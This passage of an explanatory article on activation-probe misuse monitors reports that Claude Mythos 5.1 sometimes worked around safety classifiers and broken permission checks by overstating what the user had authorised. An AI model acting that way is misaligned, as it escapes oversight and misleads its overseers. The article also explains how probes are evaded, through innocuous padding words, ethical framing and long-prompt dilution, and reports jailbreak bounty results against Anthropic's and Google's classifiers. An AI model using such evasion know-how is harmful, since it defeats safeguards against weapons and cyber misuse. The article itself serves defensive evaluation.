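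The attention probe's average AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data and 0.916 on the six outside datasets. It performed about as well as prompted or fine-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and better than those with 1 billion. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B itself worked better than probing it, but the paper contains two averages for prompting on the six outside datasets, 0.929 and 0.970, so it is unclear whether the probe was nearly as good or clearly worse.

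McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in an online summary of the work that adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, the average exceeded 0.97, which was higher than any of the language-model monitors scored. But they didn't give those monitors the same examples, so it is unclear whether the probe would have kept its lead if they had.

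### A millionfold saving and what remains of it

The team estimated that its attention probe uses about one-millionth of the compute of a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters. The probe performs about 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token, because each activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, while the monitor performs about 16 billion. The team assumed that Llama-3.3-70B was already processing the conversation, and it left out training.

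The saving is smaller when the probe selects conversations for a second model to read. McKenzie and colleagues suggest a false positive rate of 20–40% for this use. The probe misses far fewer high-stakes conversations at that rate than at 1%, but the second model has to read 20–40% of the harmless ones, so its workload is 2.5 to 5 times smaller than if it read every conversation.

Their experiments gave a similar figure. They sent the second model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, on the assumption that the probe was least certain about those, and averaged the two scores. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read 40% of conversations, the cascade did as well as the same model reading all of them. In general, the cascade matched a language model's performance with a third to a half of the compute. It did not beat the best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

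Choosing cases near the median makes sense only because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. In real traffic the median conversation is ordinary, so the second model would spend nearly all its time on conversations that nobody suspects. The researchers said they would not recommend this rule for a deployed system. Anthropic's rule doesn't have this problem because it passes the highest-scoring cases to its second model.

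### Alarm words and other failures

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Their filter for telltale words had evidently missed some. The same problem could cause the probe to miss real danger, since phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious situation.

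The probe missed other prompts because of their framing. Jokes lowered the score, and so did ethical language, as in a request that advocated "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

In one example of this, an attention probe read a prompt about a signal jammer. The word "jammer" received a high score for stakes, but the probe gave most of its attention to "research" and "purposes", which scored low, so the weighted average was low-stakes. An attacker could add such words on purpose, much as Anthropic's interpretability team had fooled a classifier with formatting instructions.

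The team tested these weaknesses only by hand, without automated or adaptive attacks, and noted that earlier research had found probes vulnerable to targeted attacks. They also had no live traffic on which to count false alarms.

Later work supports the basic comparison but suggests that high stakes are relatively easy for a probe to learn to detect. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), probes modelled on McKenzie's and trained on data about harmful answers were competitive with two text-based monitors of another open model, Qwen2.5-32B, and needed much less additional compute. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) examined how well probes trained on some kinds of conversation work on others. The training carried over almost completely for high stakes but less well for harmful content, so a developer building a misuse probe may need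 a wider range of synthetic examples than McKenzie's team did.

Neither 2025 team checked whether a probe still works after the developer updates the model. Routine updates can shift the activations that the probe was trained on. These updates include fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes still work after such updates.

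## Anthropic's production system: Constitutional Classifiers++ and the probes that followed

With Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic tested a probe on answers that a model was still writing and let attackers adapt to the probe. The 2025 studies had done neither. Anthropic described the system in January 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues presented it that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The team started with one external classifier that read every conversation. It then put a smaller classifier in front of it, replaced the smaller one with a linear probe, and finally let the probe and the remaining classifier decide together.

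### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Anthropic's first-generation system checked the prompt with one classifier and the answer with another. Further testing showed that a classifier can miss a harmful answer when it doesn't have the prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues switched to an exchange classifier, which evaluates the two together. It scores the prompt first, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It keeps its earlier computation in memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each batch.

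For the exchange classifier, the team had the existing input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, read answers as well. It needed no special training for this. The new setup used about 50% more compute than the first-generation system, which had used a smaller model for the answers.

To compare the two systems, Anthropic paid people to attack them, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Participants had to find a single strategy that produced detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. The team counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it achieved at least half the unguarded model's score on more than five of the eight questions.

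Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the first-generation system and two in about 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one vulnerability in the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the guarded model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack on the first-generation design and to 32.3% under another. But the wide gap between the two results suggested to the researchers that attackers could find other strategies that preserved more of the model's ability.

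### A smaller model in front

The next version was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was an internal model about a third the size of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The team set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of its own past attack data, which meant sending about 10% of ordinary traffic to the second.

This system needed 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The larger part of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which needed a third of the compute of the old one when used alone. The cascade and everything else account for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier.

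The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it reads, the first stage uses about 0.33 on every exchange. The second stage adds only 0.1 on average because it reads one exchange in ten, so the first stage's share is 0.33 / 0.43. A probe could do the first stage's job, deciding which exchanges needed a closer look, with almost no extra compute.

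### A linear probe on every layer

Unlike McKenzie and colleagues' probe, which used a single layer, Anthropic's uses every layer of the guarded model. It joins a token's activations from all the layers into one vector and takes a weighted sum of the entries. On Llama-3.3-70B, such a probe would have 655,360 weights (80 layers × 8,192 activations per layer). The probe is still linear and still adds very little compute.

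For the experiments, the team trained the probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using the same synthetic exchanges as for the cascade. A classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 gave each exchange a score between 0 and 1, and the probe learned to predict that score. Plain yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the training set did not help.

With the dimensions above and two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up about 1.3 megabytes, and those for a 20,000-token exchange about 26 gigabytes. Cunningham and colleagues found it much faster to rerun the language model during training than to move saved activations in and out of storage. They could also train several versions of the probe at once on the same fresh activations.

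### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

A live monitor has to score an answer before it is complete, but each training label describes a whole exchange. Two exchanges might begin with the same 100 tokens, in which a user asks how a laboratory incubator works and the model explains. Exchange A then turns to growing a dangerous pathogen and is labelled 1, while exchange B turns to making yoghurt and is labelled 0. The shared opening is harmless, so a good monitor would give it a low score in both cases.

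Ordinary training pushes up the probe's score on the opening. If p is the score at some token in the opening, the two exchanges together contribute a loss of −ln p − ln(1 − p) at that token. This loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.39, while the correct low score of 0.05 would give a loss of 3.05. The probe therefore learns to score a harmless opening at about 0.5, and with a threshold near that value it could interrupt many innocent conversations.

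Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The first was to smooth the scores over a sliding window. Let xₜ be the joined activations at token t. The probe computes a raw score for each token and averages the latest M of them:

zₜ = w·xₜ + b

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with M = 16

These are scores before the sigmoid, so 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If 15 tokens score −3 and one stray token scores 13, the average is −2, well on the harmless side. That one token would have to score more than 45 to raise the average above 0.

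The second change was to weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently thinks the exchange is:

loss = Σₜ aₜ·ℓ(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ)), where aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is the exchange's label and ℓ is the same loss as in ordinary training. Both sums start at token M, the first token with a full window behind it. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

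Suppose exchange A has 200 smoothed scores, −3 for each of the 100 in the harmless opening and 3 for each of the 100 in the harmful part. A good monitor should produce scores like these. With equal weights, the average loss is 1.55, almost all of it from the opening. With softmax weights, the opening receives only 0.25% of the total weight and the loss falls to 0.06, so training barely penalises the probe for scoring the harmless opening low.

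The same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. If all 200 scores in exchange B are −3, the loss is 0.05. If ten of them rise to 3, the loss increases to only 0.20 with equal weighting, but to 2.9 with softmax weighting. This suits a live monitor, because a single flag can cut off the rest of an answer. McKenzie and colleagues had also used a softmax, but to combine the scores of a finished text into one overall score.

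After training, the probe smooths its scores with the exponential moving average from Anthropic's 2025 study instead of the sliding window. This requires storing only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores. The team did not try training with the moving average, so the probe was optimised for slightly different smoothing from the kind it uses in deployment.

### Which choices mattered

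The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, using only participants whose attempts were not in the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared attack success rates. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and the classifier never flagged it. A flag near the end of a harmful answer counted as a successful defence, and the researchers acknowledge that this may make the classifiers look better than they are.

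A probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting did worst. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A smoothing window of about 16 tokens worked better than a much shorter or longer one. The team also tried training on the highest probability reached so far in the exchange, which resembles how a live monitor works. This did worse than the softmax loss, possibly because only the highest-scoring position affects each update. A version that introduced the maximum gradually, as Sharma and colleagues had done for their first-generation output classifier, also did worse.

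Reading every layer substantially improved the probe. The all-layer probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, lower than any version with fewer layers. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, it beat the smaller external classifier and almost matched the one based on Haiku 4.5.

However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. WildChat is a collection of general conversations, so a probe can meet a 0.1% target there and still often flag harmless requests from biologists and chemists. This is one reason to have a second classifier check the probe's flags.

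### Combining the probe with the external classifier

In an ordinary cascade, the second stage's output replaces the first's. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging the probe's score with the external classifier's worked better. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier gave a much lower attack success rate than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two external classifiers, which took more compute.

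An ensemble works best when its members are accurate but make different mistakes. To check whether the classifiers' mistakes differed, the team ranked the attack exchanges by each classifier's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation between the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers. Anthropic concluded that the probe picks up signals the external classifiers miss, and vice versa.

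The results fit that conclusion, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4, while the external classifiers come from Haiku 4.5 and a smaller internal model. An external classifier based on Sonnet 4 might have disagreed with Haiku 4.5 just as much, in which case the benefit would come from using a different language model, not from reading activations. The team also chose the best mixture for each pair on the same data it used to measure success, which slightly inflates the scores of all the ensembles. This probably matters little for the pairing of the probe and the Haiku classifier, because an equal mixture did almost as well as the best one.

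In the production system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is answering. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, equivalent to a probability of 0.88. If the external classifier gives it −3, the final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, a probability of 0.44. If the external classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65, a probability of 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks the exchange in the second case even though the external classifier rates it as harmless. The probe's share of the influence isn't necessarily 55%, because it also depends on how widely each classifier's scores vary.

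### A month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, where it scored real conversations but its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the external classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so it would have allowed more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

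The table compares the production system with its predecessors. "First generation" is the team's own rebuild of the original design. Cunningham and colleagues did not publish the 95% intervals, which are calculated by assuming that discoveries occur randomly at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution).

| System | Compute (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
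|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The published details account almost exactly for the drop in compute from 27.8 to 3.5. Replacing the first-stage language model with a probe, which uses almost no compute itself, removes 77% of the cascade's compute and leaves 6.4. The probe also sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10%, which reduces the figure to 3.5. Anthropic's estimate of about 1% extra compute is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a different model from the one in the shadow deployment.

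In an experiment on the saved attacks, a similar cascade outperformed the Haiku 4.5 classifier with a hundredth of its compute, which would mean escalating about one exchange in a hundred. The production system escalates 5.5% of exchanges, so it uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the same classifier on all of them.

The production system refused 0.05% of exchanges. Anthropic advertises this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025, but the drop is only about 32% from the rebuilt first-generation system's 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused less than the production system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so the production system refuses about 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade it replaced.

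It is also unclear how comparable these rates are. In one part of the paper, Cunningham and colleagues say the production system's 0.05% comes from the month-long shadow deployment, but in an appendix they say all four rates come from the first week after deployment. The traffic and the guarded models may also have differed. Anthropic calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate for harmless queries could be slightly lower.

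### How strong is the evidence of robustness?

Anthropic describes the production system as substantially more robust than its predecessors. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but one discovery is too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the production system's interval overlaps with all the others.

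Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. Participants found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first-generation and production systems combined, and 22% of the attempts were on the production system. If the two were equally vulnerable, one or none of the 14 would be in the production system about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the production system and the two-stage cascade gives a probability of slightly more than 50%. The data are compatible with the production system being better than the cascade or about three times worse.

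The evidence is somewhat better for exchange classifiers as a group. The three systems that read the prompt and answer together had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the newer systems 4% to 5% of the time. That supports the change from separate classifiers to an exchange classifier, although the comparison was chosen after the results were known. The more defensible claim for the probe is that Anthropic cut compute eightfold without a detectable loss of robustness, since the comparison doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break.

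The attack campaigns also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria, and increased the rewards for strategies that worked on every question. These changes should have helped attackers, so the comparison may understate the improvement over the first generation. The team counted only attempts by participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so a system that refused less often would lose more participants from the count, which would raise its apparent vulnerability rate.

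Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on a strict definition, under which a strategy must get answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Earlier in the same paper, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The high-risk vulnerability in the production system worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it would arguably qualify under that broader definition.

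Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers find. As with the production system, participants found no strategy that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 30 hours needed to find the production system's one vulnerability is also weak evidence of robustness. Cunningham and colleagues present it as the longest minimum discovery time of any system, but because there was only one discovery, it is also the average, which is shorter than the cascade's average of 33 hours.

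The bounty filled part of the gap left by Anthropic's 2025 study, because people attacked a working system with a probe in it and could adjust to its refusals. But they attacked the probe and the external classifier together, so their results can't show how well the probe would hold up alone. Anthropic claims in its announcement that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The paper doesn't test this directly. Its closest evidence is the probe's performance on the saved attacks, which nobody had designed to fool a probe.

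During development and testing, the team found that ordinary software bugs could allow effective jailbreaks. It recommends testing the whole chain from the user's prompt to the final decision, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the surrounding software doesn't run it correctly.

### Cyber probes and later safeguards

Constitutional Classifiers++ covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic extended its use of probes to hacking in February 2026, when it announced six new cybersecurity probes in the launch post for Claude Opus 4.6 to help it track different kinds of misuse. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote in a post published with the model that the probes measure activations while Claude generates a response and can detect specific harms at scale.

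Unlike the probe in the January system, these probes were used at launch to help Anthropic's staff find and respond to misuse. Blocking was only a possibility, since both posts said that the company "may" introduce real-time intervention. Carlini and colleagues expected blocking to cause friction for legitimate research and some defensive work. Someone who asks for help finding a flaw in a program could want to repair it or exploit it, and the activations may look much alike in both cases. If a probe only alerts an investigator, the investigator has time to check what the user intends.

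Neither post gives an error rate, a threshold or an architecture for the cyber probes, so outsiders know much less about them than about the January system, for which Anthropic published all the main design choices.

Anthropic also used probes on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it restricted to vetted partners in April 2026. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, Anthropic used "probe classifiers" similar to Constitutional Classifiers to monitor three categories of use, including prohibited use. Restricting access prevented some of the misuse that would have to be blocked on a public model.

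Anthropic faced that problem in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, an article on the security news site Help Net Security (2026), reported that the model's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train another model on Claude's outputs. When they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user receives a notice. Anthropic can therefore tolerate more false positives, because a user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

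The new safeguards apparently flag more traffic than the January system did. Anthropic said they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which is not directly comparable with the January system's 0.05% of exchanges. If a session had 20 exchanges and the classifiers flagged each one independently, a 5% chance of at least one flag would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the January rate. The new classifiers also cover more subjects. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but this is hard to compare with the earlier results without knowing the number of attempts or how Anthropic defined the term.

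These classifiers probably include probes, given the continuity with Anthropic's earlier systems, but the term "classifier" isn't enough to confirm it. Anthropic uses the term both for external language models and for systems that begin with a probe, such as Constitutional Classifiers++. It uses the same term in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the September versions of these models. The two share the same weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users.

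According to the executive summary, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. They still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Later that month, Claude Opus 5.5 became the first Opus model to launch with similar safeguards, according to Anthropic's product page.

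While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task. Classifiers that Anthropic trained to catch malicious users may not be well suited to this behaviour, since the user may have asked for nothing harmful.

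The newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic again described Fable as the version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

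Blocks can fall because the classifiers make fewer mistakes, because they let more harmful requests through, or because Anthropic has decided to permit more. The wide margin on Fable 5.1 blocked many harmless requests, so blocks could plausibly fall a lot without any loss of protection. Confirming this would require false positive and false negative rates for both versions on the same requests.

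## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published a paper on its own production probes in January 2026, the same month as Constitutional Classifiers++, and revised it in February. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyber attacks among users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probe reads one layer, halfway through the model, and covers only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer of Claude and also covers the answer.

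As with Anthropic's cyber probes, legitimate requests can look much like attacks. Harmful requests are even harder to detect in long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a user can paste in several software repositories along with a question, and a harmful request may take up only a few lines.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

The mean linear probe averages its weighted sums over all n tokens of a prompt:

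score = (1/n) Σₜ w·xₜ + b

Suppose the constant b is 0, each of the 200 tokens in a harmful request scores 6, and each token of ordinary code scores −2. The table shows how the average score changes as the user adds code around the request.

| Prompt | Average score | Probability after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 6 | 0.998 |
| The request and 800 tokens of code | −0.4 | 0.40 |
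| The request and 899,800 tokens of code | −1.998 | 0.1194 |
| 900,000 tokens of code | −2 | 0.1192 |

The last two probabilities differ by 0.0002. Ordinary prompts differ by far more than that, so no threshold can distinguish the prompt with the harmful request. Each harmful token would need a score of about 9,000 to raise the average to 0.

In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the mean linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The team had trained the probe only on short prompts, because long ones produce too many activations to handle easily. Such a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. The team therefore looked for a design that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

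### Attention, maxima and rolling windows

The new designs first pass each activation xₜ through a small two-layer neural network, with 100 units per layer, to produce a shorter vector yₜ. Because of this network, the probes are no longer linear, and training can end at different solutions depending on the random starting weights. The team trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data.

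An attention probe then decides how much each token should count. Kantamneni and colleagues' version had one pair of learned vectors, v to score a token and q to weight it. Google's has several pairs, called heads, and adds up their results:

score = Σₕ Σₜ aₕₜ(vₕ·yₜ), where aₕₜ = exp(qₕ·yₜ) / Σₛ exp(qₕ·yₛ)

Attention helps, but harmful tokens can still be outweighed in a very long prompt. For the same harmful request and a single head that scores tokens as before, if q·y is 5 higher for a harmful token than for ordinary code, each harmful token gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the 1,000-token prompt, the harmful tokens together get 97% of the weight and the score is 5.8. In the 900,000-token prompt, they get 3% and the score is −1.7. Giving them half the weight there would take a gap of 8.4, and training on short prompts does not require a gap that large.

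The results fit this explanation. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, an attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. The probe triggered too rarely, although they write that attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts".

Their MultiMax design drops the weights and takes the highest score that each head gives to any token:

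score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ)

Extra code can't lower a maximum, so the request scores at least 6 at any length. But, as with the moving-average probe, a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that happens to score above the threshold. If each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. A probe trained with attention and switched to MultiMax for testing caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Using MultiMax in both training and testing cut those false alarms to 7.8%, and the probe missed 0.4% of long attacks.

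For further experiments, the team selected the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe. It combines attention with the rolling windows that McKenzie and colleagues had tried, and looks at ten tokens at a time:

rₜ = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ, where j runs from t − 9 to t

score = the highest rₜ in the prompt

Here vⱼ = v·yⱼ and aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ). The formula is for one of the selected probe's ten heads. Ten harmful tokens in a row still score 6, however long the prompt is. A single stray token with a score of 6 and ordinary weight brings its window only to −1.2. The window protects less well against a stray token that attracts attention. One with 148 times the weight of its neighbours would bring the window to 5.5. In the tests, the selected probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

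### Running sums

Attention inside a language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the prompt's length. An attention probe avoids this because q stays the same after training. A token's weight before normalisation depends on that token alone, so the probe needs to keep only two numbers for each head: the sum of the weights so far, Z, and the weighted average so far, A. When a new token arrives with weight a and value v, the probe updates both:

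Zₙₑw = Z + a

Aₙₑw = A + (a / Zₙₑw)(v − A)

Suppose Z is 4 and A is −1, and the next token has a weight of 6 and a value of 4. Z becomes 10, and A becomes −1 + (6/10) × (4 − (−1)) = 2. Recomputing the whole average gives the same result, (4 × −1 + 6 × 4) / 10 = 2.

The probe can then discard the token's activation. A million-token prompt needs a million small updates but no more memory than a short prompt. The probe stores the logarithm of Z instead of Z itself, because the exponentials can become too large for a computer to represent. The rolling-window version also keeps the last ten weights and values for each head, along with the highest window average so far. A probe could use the same method to keep a running score while Gemini writes an answer, but the team tested only complete prompts.

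### Nine test sets and one weighted error

The training set was small, with 3,175 texts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The team then tested each classifier on nine other sets of prompts and gave the errors different weights.

| Test sets | Contents | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, short and long | Coding requests from users. The long ones include public code repositories and average more than 900,000 tokens | 50 |
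| Harmless security prompts, single-turn and multi-turn | For example, a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened | 2 |
| Attacks | Short, long and multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks, and attacks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 |

The weighted error combines the average error rate in each group:

error = (50F + 2H + 5M) / 57

F is the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, H is the false positive rate on harmless security prompts, and M is the false negative rate on attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, F is 0.5%, H is 16.9% and M is 11.5%, so the error is (25 + 33.8 + 57.5) / 57 = 2.04%. This error is useful for ranking classifiers, but it isn't the share of prompts that Flash gets wrong.

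With these weights, one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts costs as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The team chose them because attacks are rare and almost everyone who uses Gemini sends ordinary prompts. They considered occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable. (The formula above reproduces the published errors. The one printed in the paper weights each of the nine sets separately, which would give larger numbers, though Flash would still have the lowest.)

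The team chose each probe's threshold by minimising the same kind of error on validation data, which contained only short prompts. A threshold that produces few false alarms on short prompts can produce many on long ones, especially when the score is a maximum.

### How the probes compared with Gemini

For comparison, the team prompted three versions of Gemini to act as external classifiers. Each received a fixed instruction followed by the user's prompt and returned a verdict. The team also tried eight alternative instructions, but none lowered both error rates.

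| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25% | 13.1% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, tested with MultiMax | 1.85% | 11.5% | 1.7% | 2.50% |
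| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 1.72% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe | 1.23% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on short prompts | 0% | 3.3% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25% | 14.8% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Mean linear probe | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 13.55% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |

The selected probe came fairly close to Flash and Pro and beat Flash-Lite. It was better than Flash at recognising harmless security questions, and it missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. But it flagged ordinary prompts more often and missed more attacks overall.

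Kramár and colleagues write that the version tested with MultiMax "outperforms all LLMs", but its error of 2.50% is lower than Flash-Lite's and higher than Flash's and Pro's. The claim may be left over from an earlier draft, which gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weighting, the selected probe beat all three language models, with an error of 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The version tested with MultiMax had an error of 0.95%, slightly higher than Pro's.

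The team changed the weights because the probes were missing too many attacks. At its earlier threshold, the selected probe missed 70% of the attacks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the choice between a probe and a language model depends partly on how much a missed attack matters to the developer. A probe also has the advantage that the developer can adjust its threshold to suit any set of weights, while the prompted models returned only a verdict.

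The moving-average linear probe, the design from Anthropic's 2025 study, caught 95% of multi-turn attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn security conversations, probably because it reacted to security topics in general. Testing it only on attacks would have missed these false alarms. Most of its weighted error, however, came from false alarms on long ordinary prompts.

The comparison may understate how well linear probes can perform. When the team tried the same designs on public datasets with an open model, Gemma-2-9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues' study reached 0.95 on the same tasks. Kramár and colleagues think the difference arose because they had tuned their training settings for much larger probes. Better settings might therefore improve the linear results on Gemini too, although averaging over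 a long prompt would still dilute the signal. The team also didn't test a linear probe that reads every layer, the change that greatly improved Anthropic's probe.

An ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs on those public datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source. Its median AUROC was 0.98. A developer whose users send only short prompts may not need a rolling window.

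The ranking among the best classifiers is uncertain. The published percentages for harmless multi-turn security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that test set probably contained only 61 conversations. The selected probe flagged seven of them, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The paper's error bars for probes leave out this uncertainty because they show how much results would vary with different starting weights, while those for language models show variation across different test prompts.

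The selected probe's advantage over the simple probes is better established. When the team resampled their 100 training runs, it beat both linear probes every time and the short-prompt attention probe more than 99% of the time. It tied with AlphaEvolve's final probe, winning 51% of the time. Picking the best of 100 runs typically lowered the error by only about 0.3 percentage points, while changing the design lowered it by almost 4.

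### Training on long prompts and searching for better designs

The best probe in the table is an ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts. Training it took 22 times as much compute. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, a single million-token prompt would produce about 16 gigabytes of activations at one layer, at two bytes per number. The activations for Google's full set of long prompts didn't fit in the memory of its AI chips, so the team built a system that loaded them in pieces.

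Whether a 22-fold increase matters depends on how often a developer trains probes. It might be worthwhile for one final probe, since the error is slightly lower, but it is a serious obstacle for a team that wants to compare thousands of designs. Kramár and colleagues don't say what the increase amounts to in money or hours.

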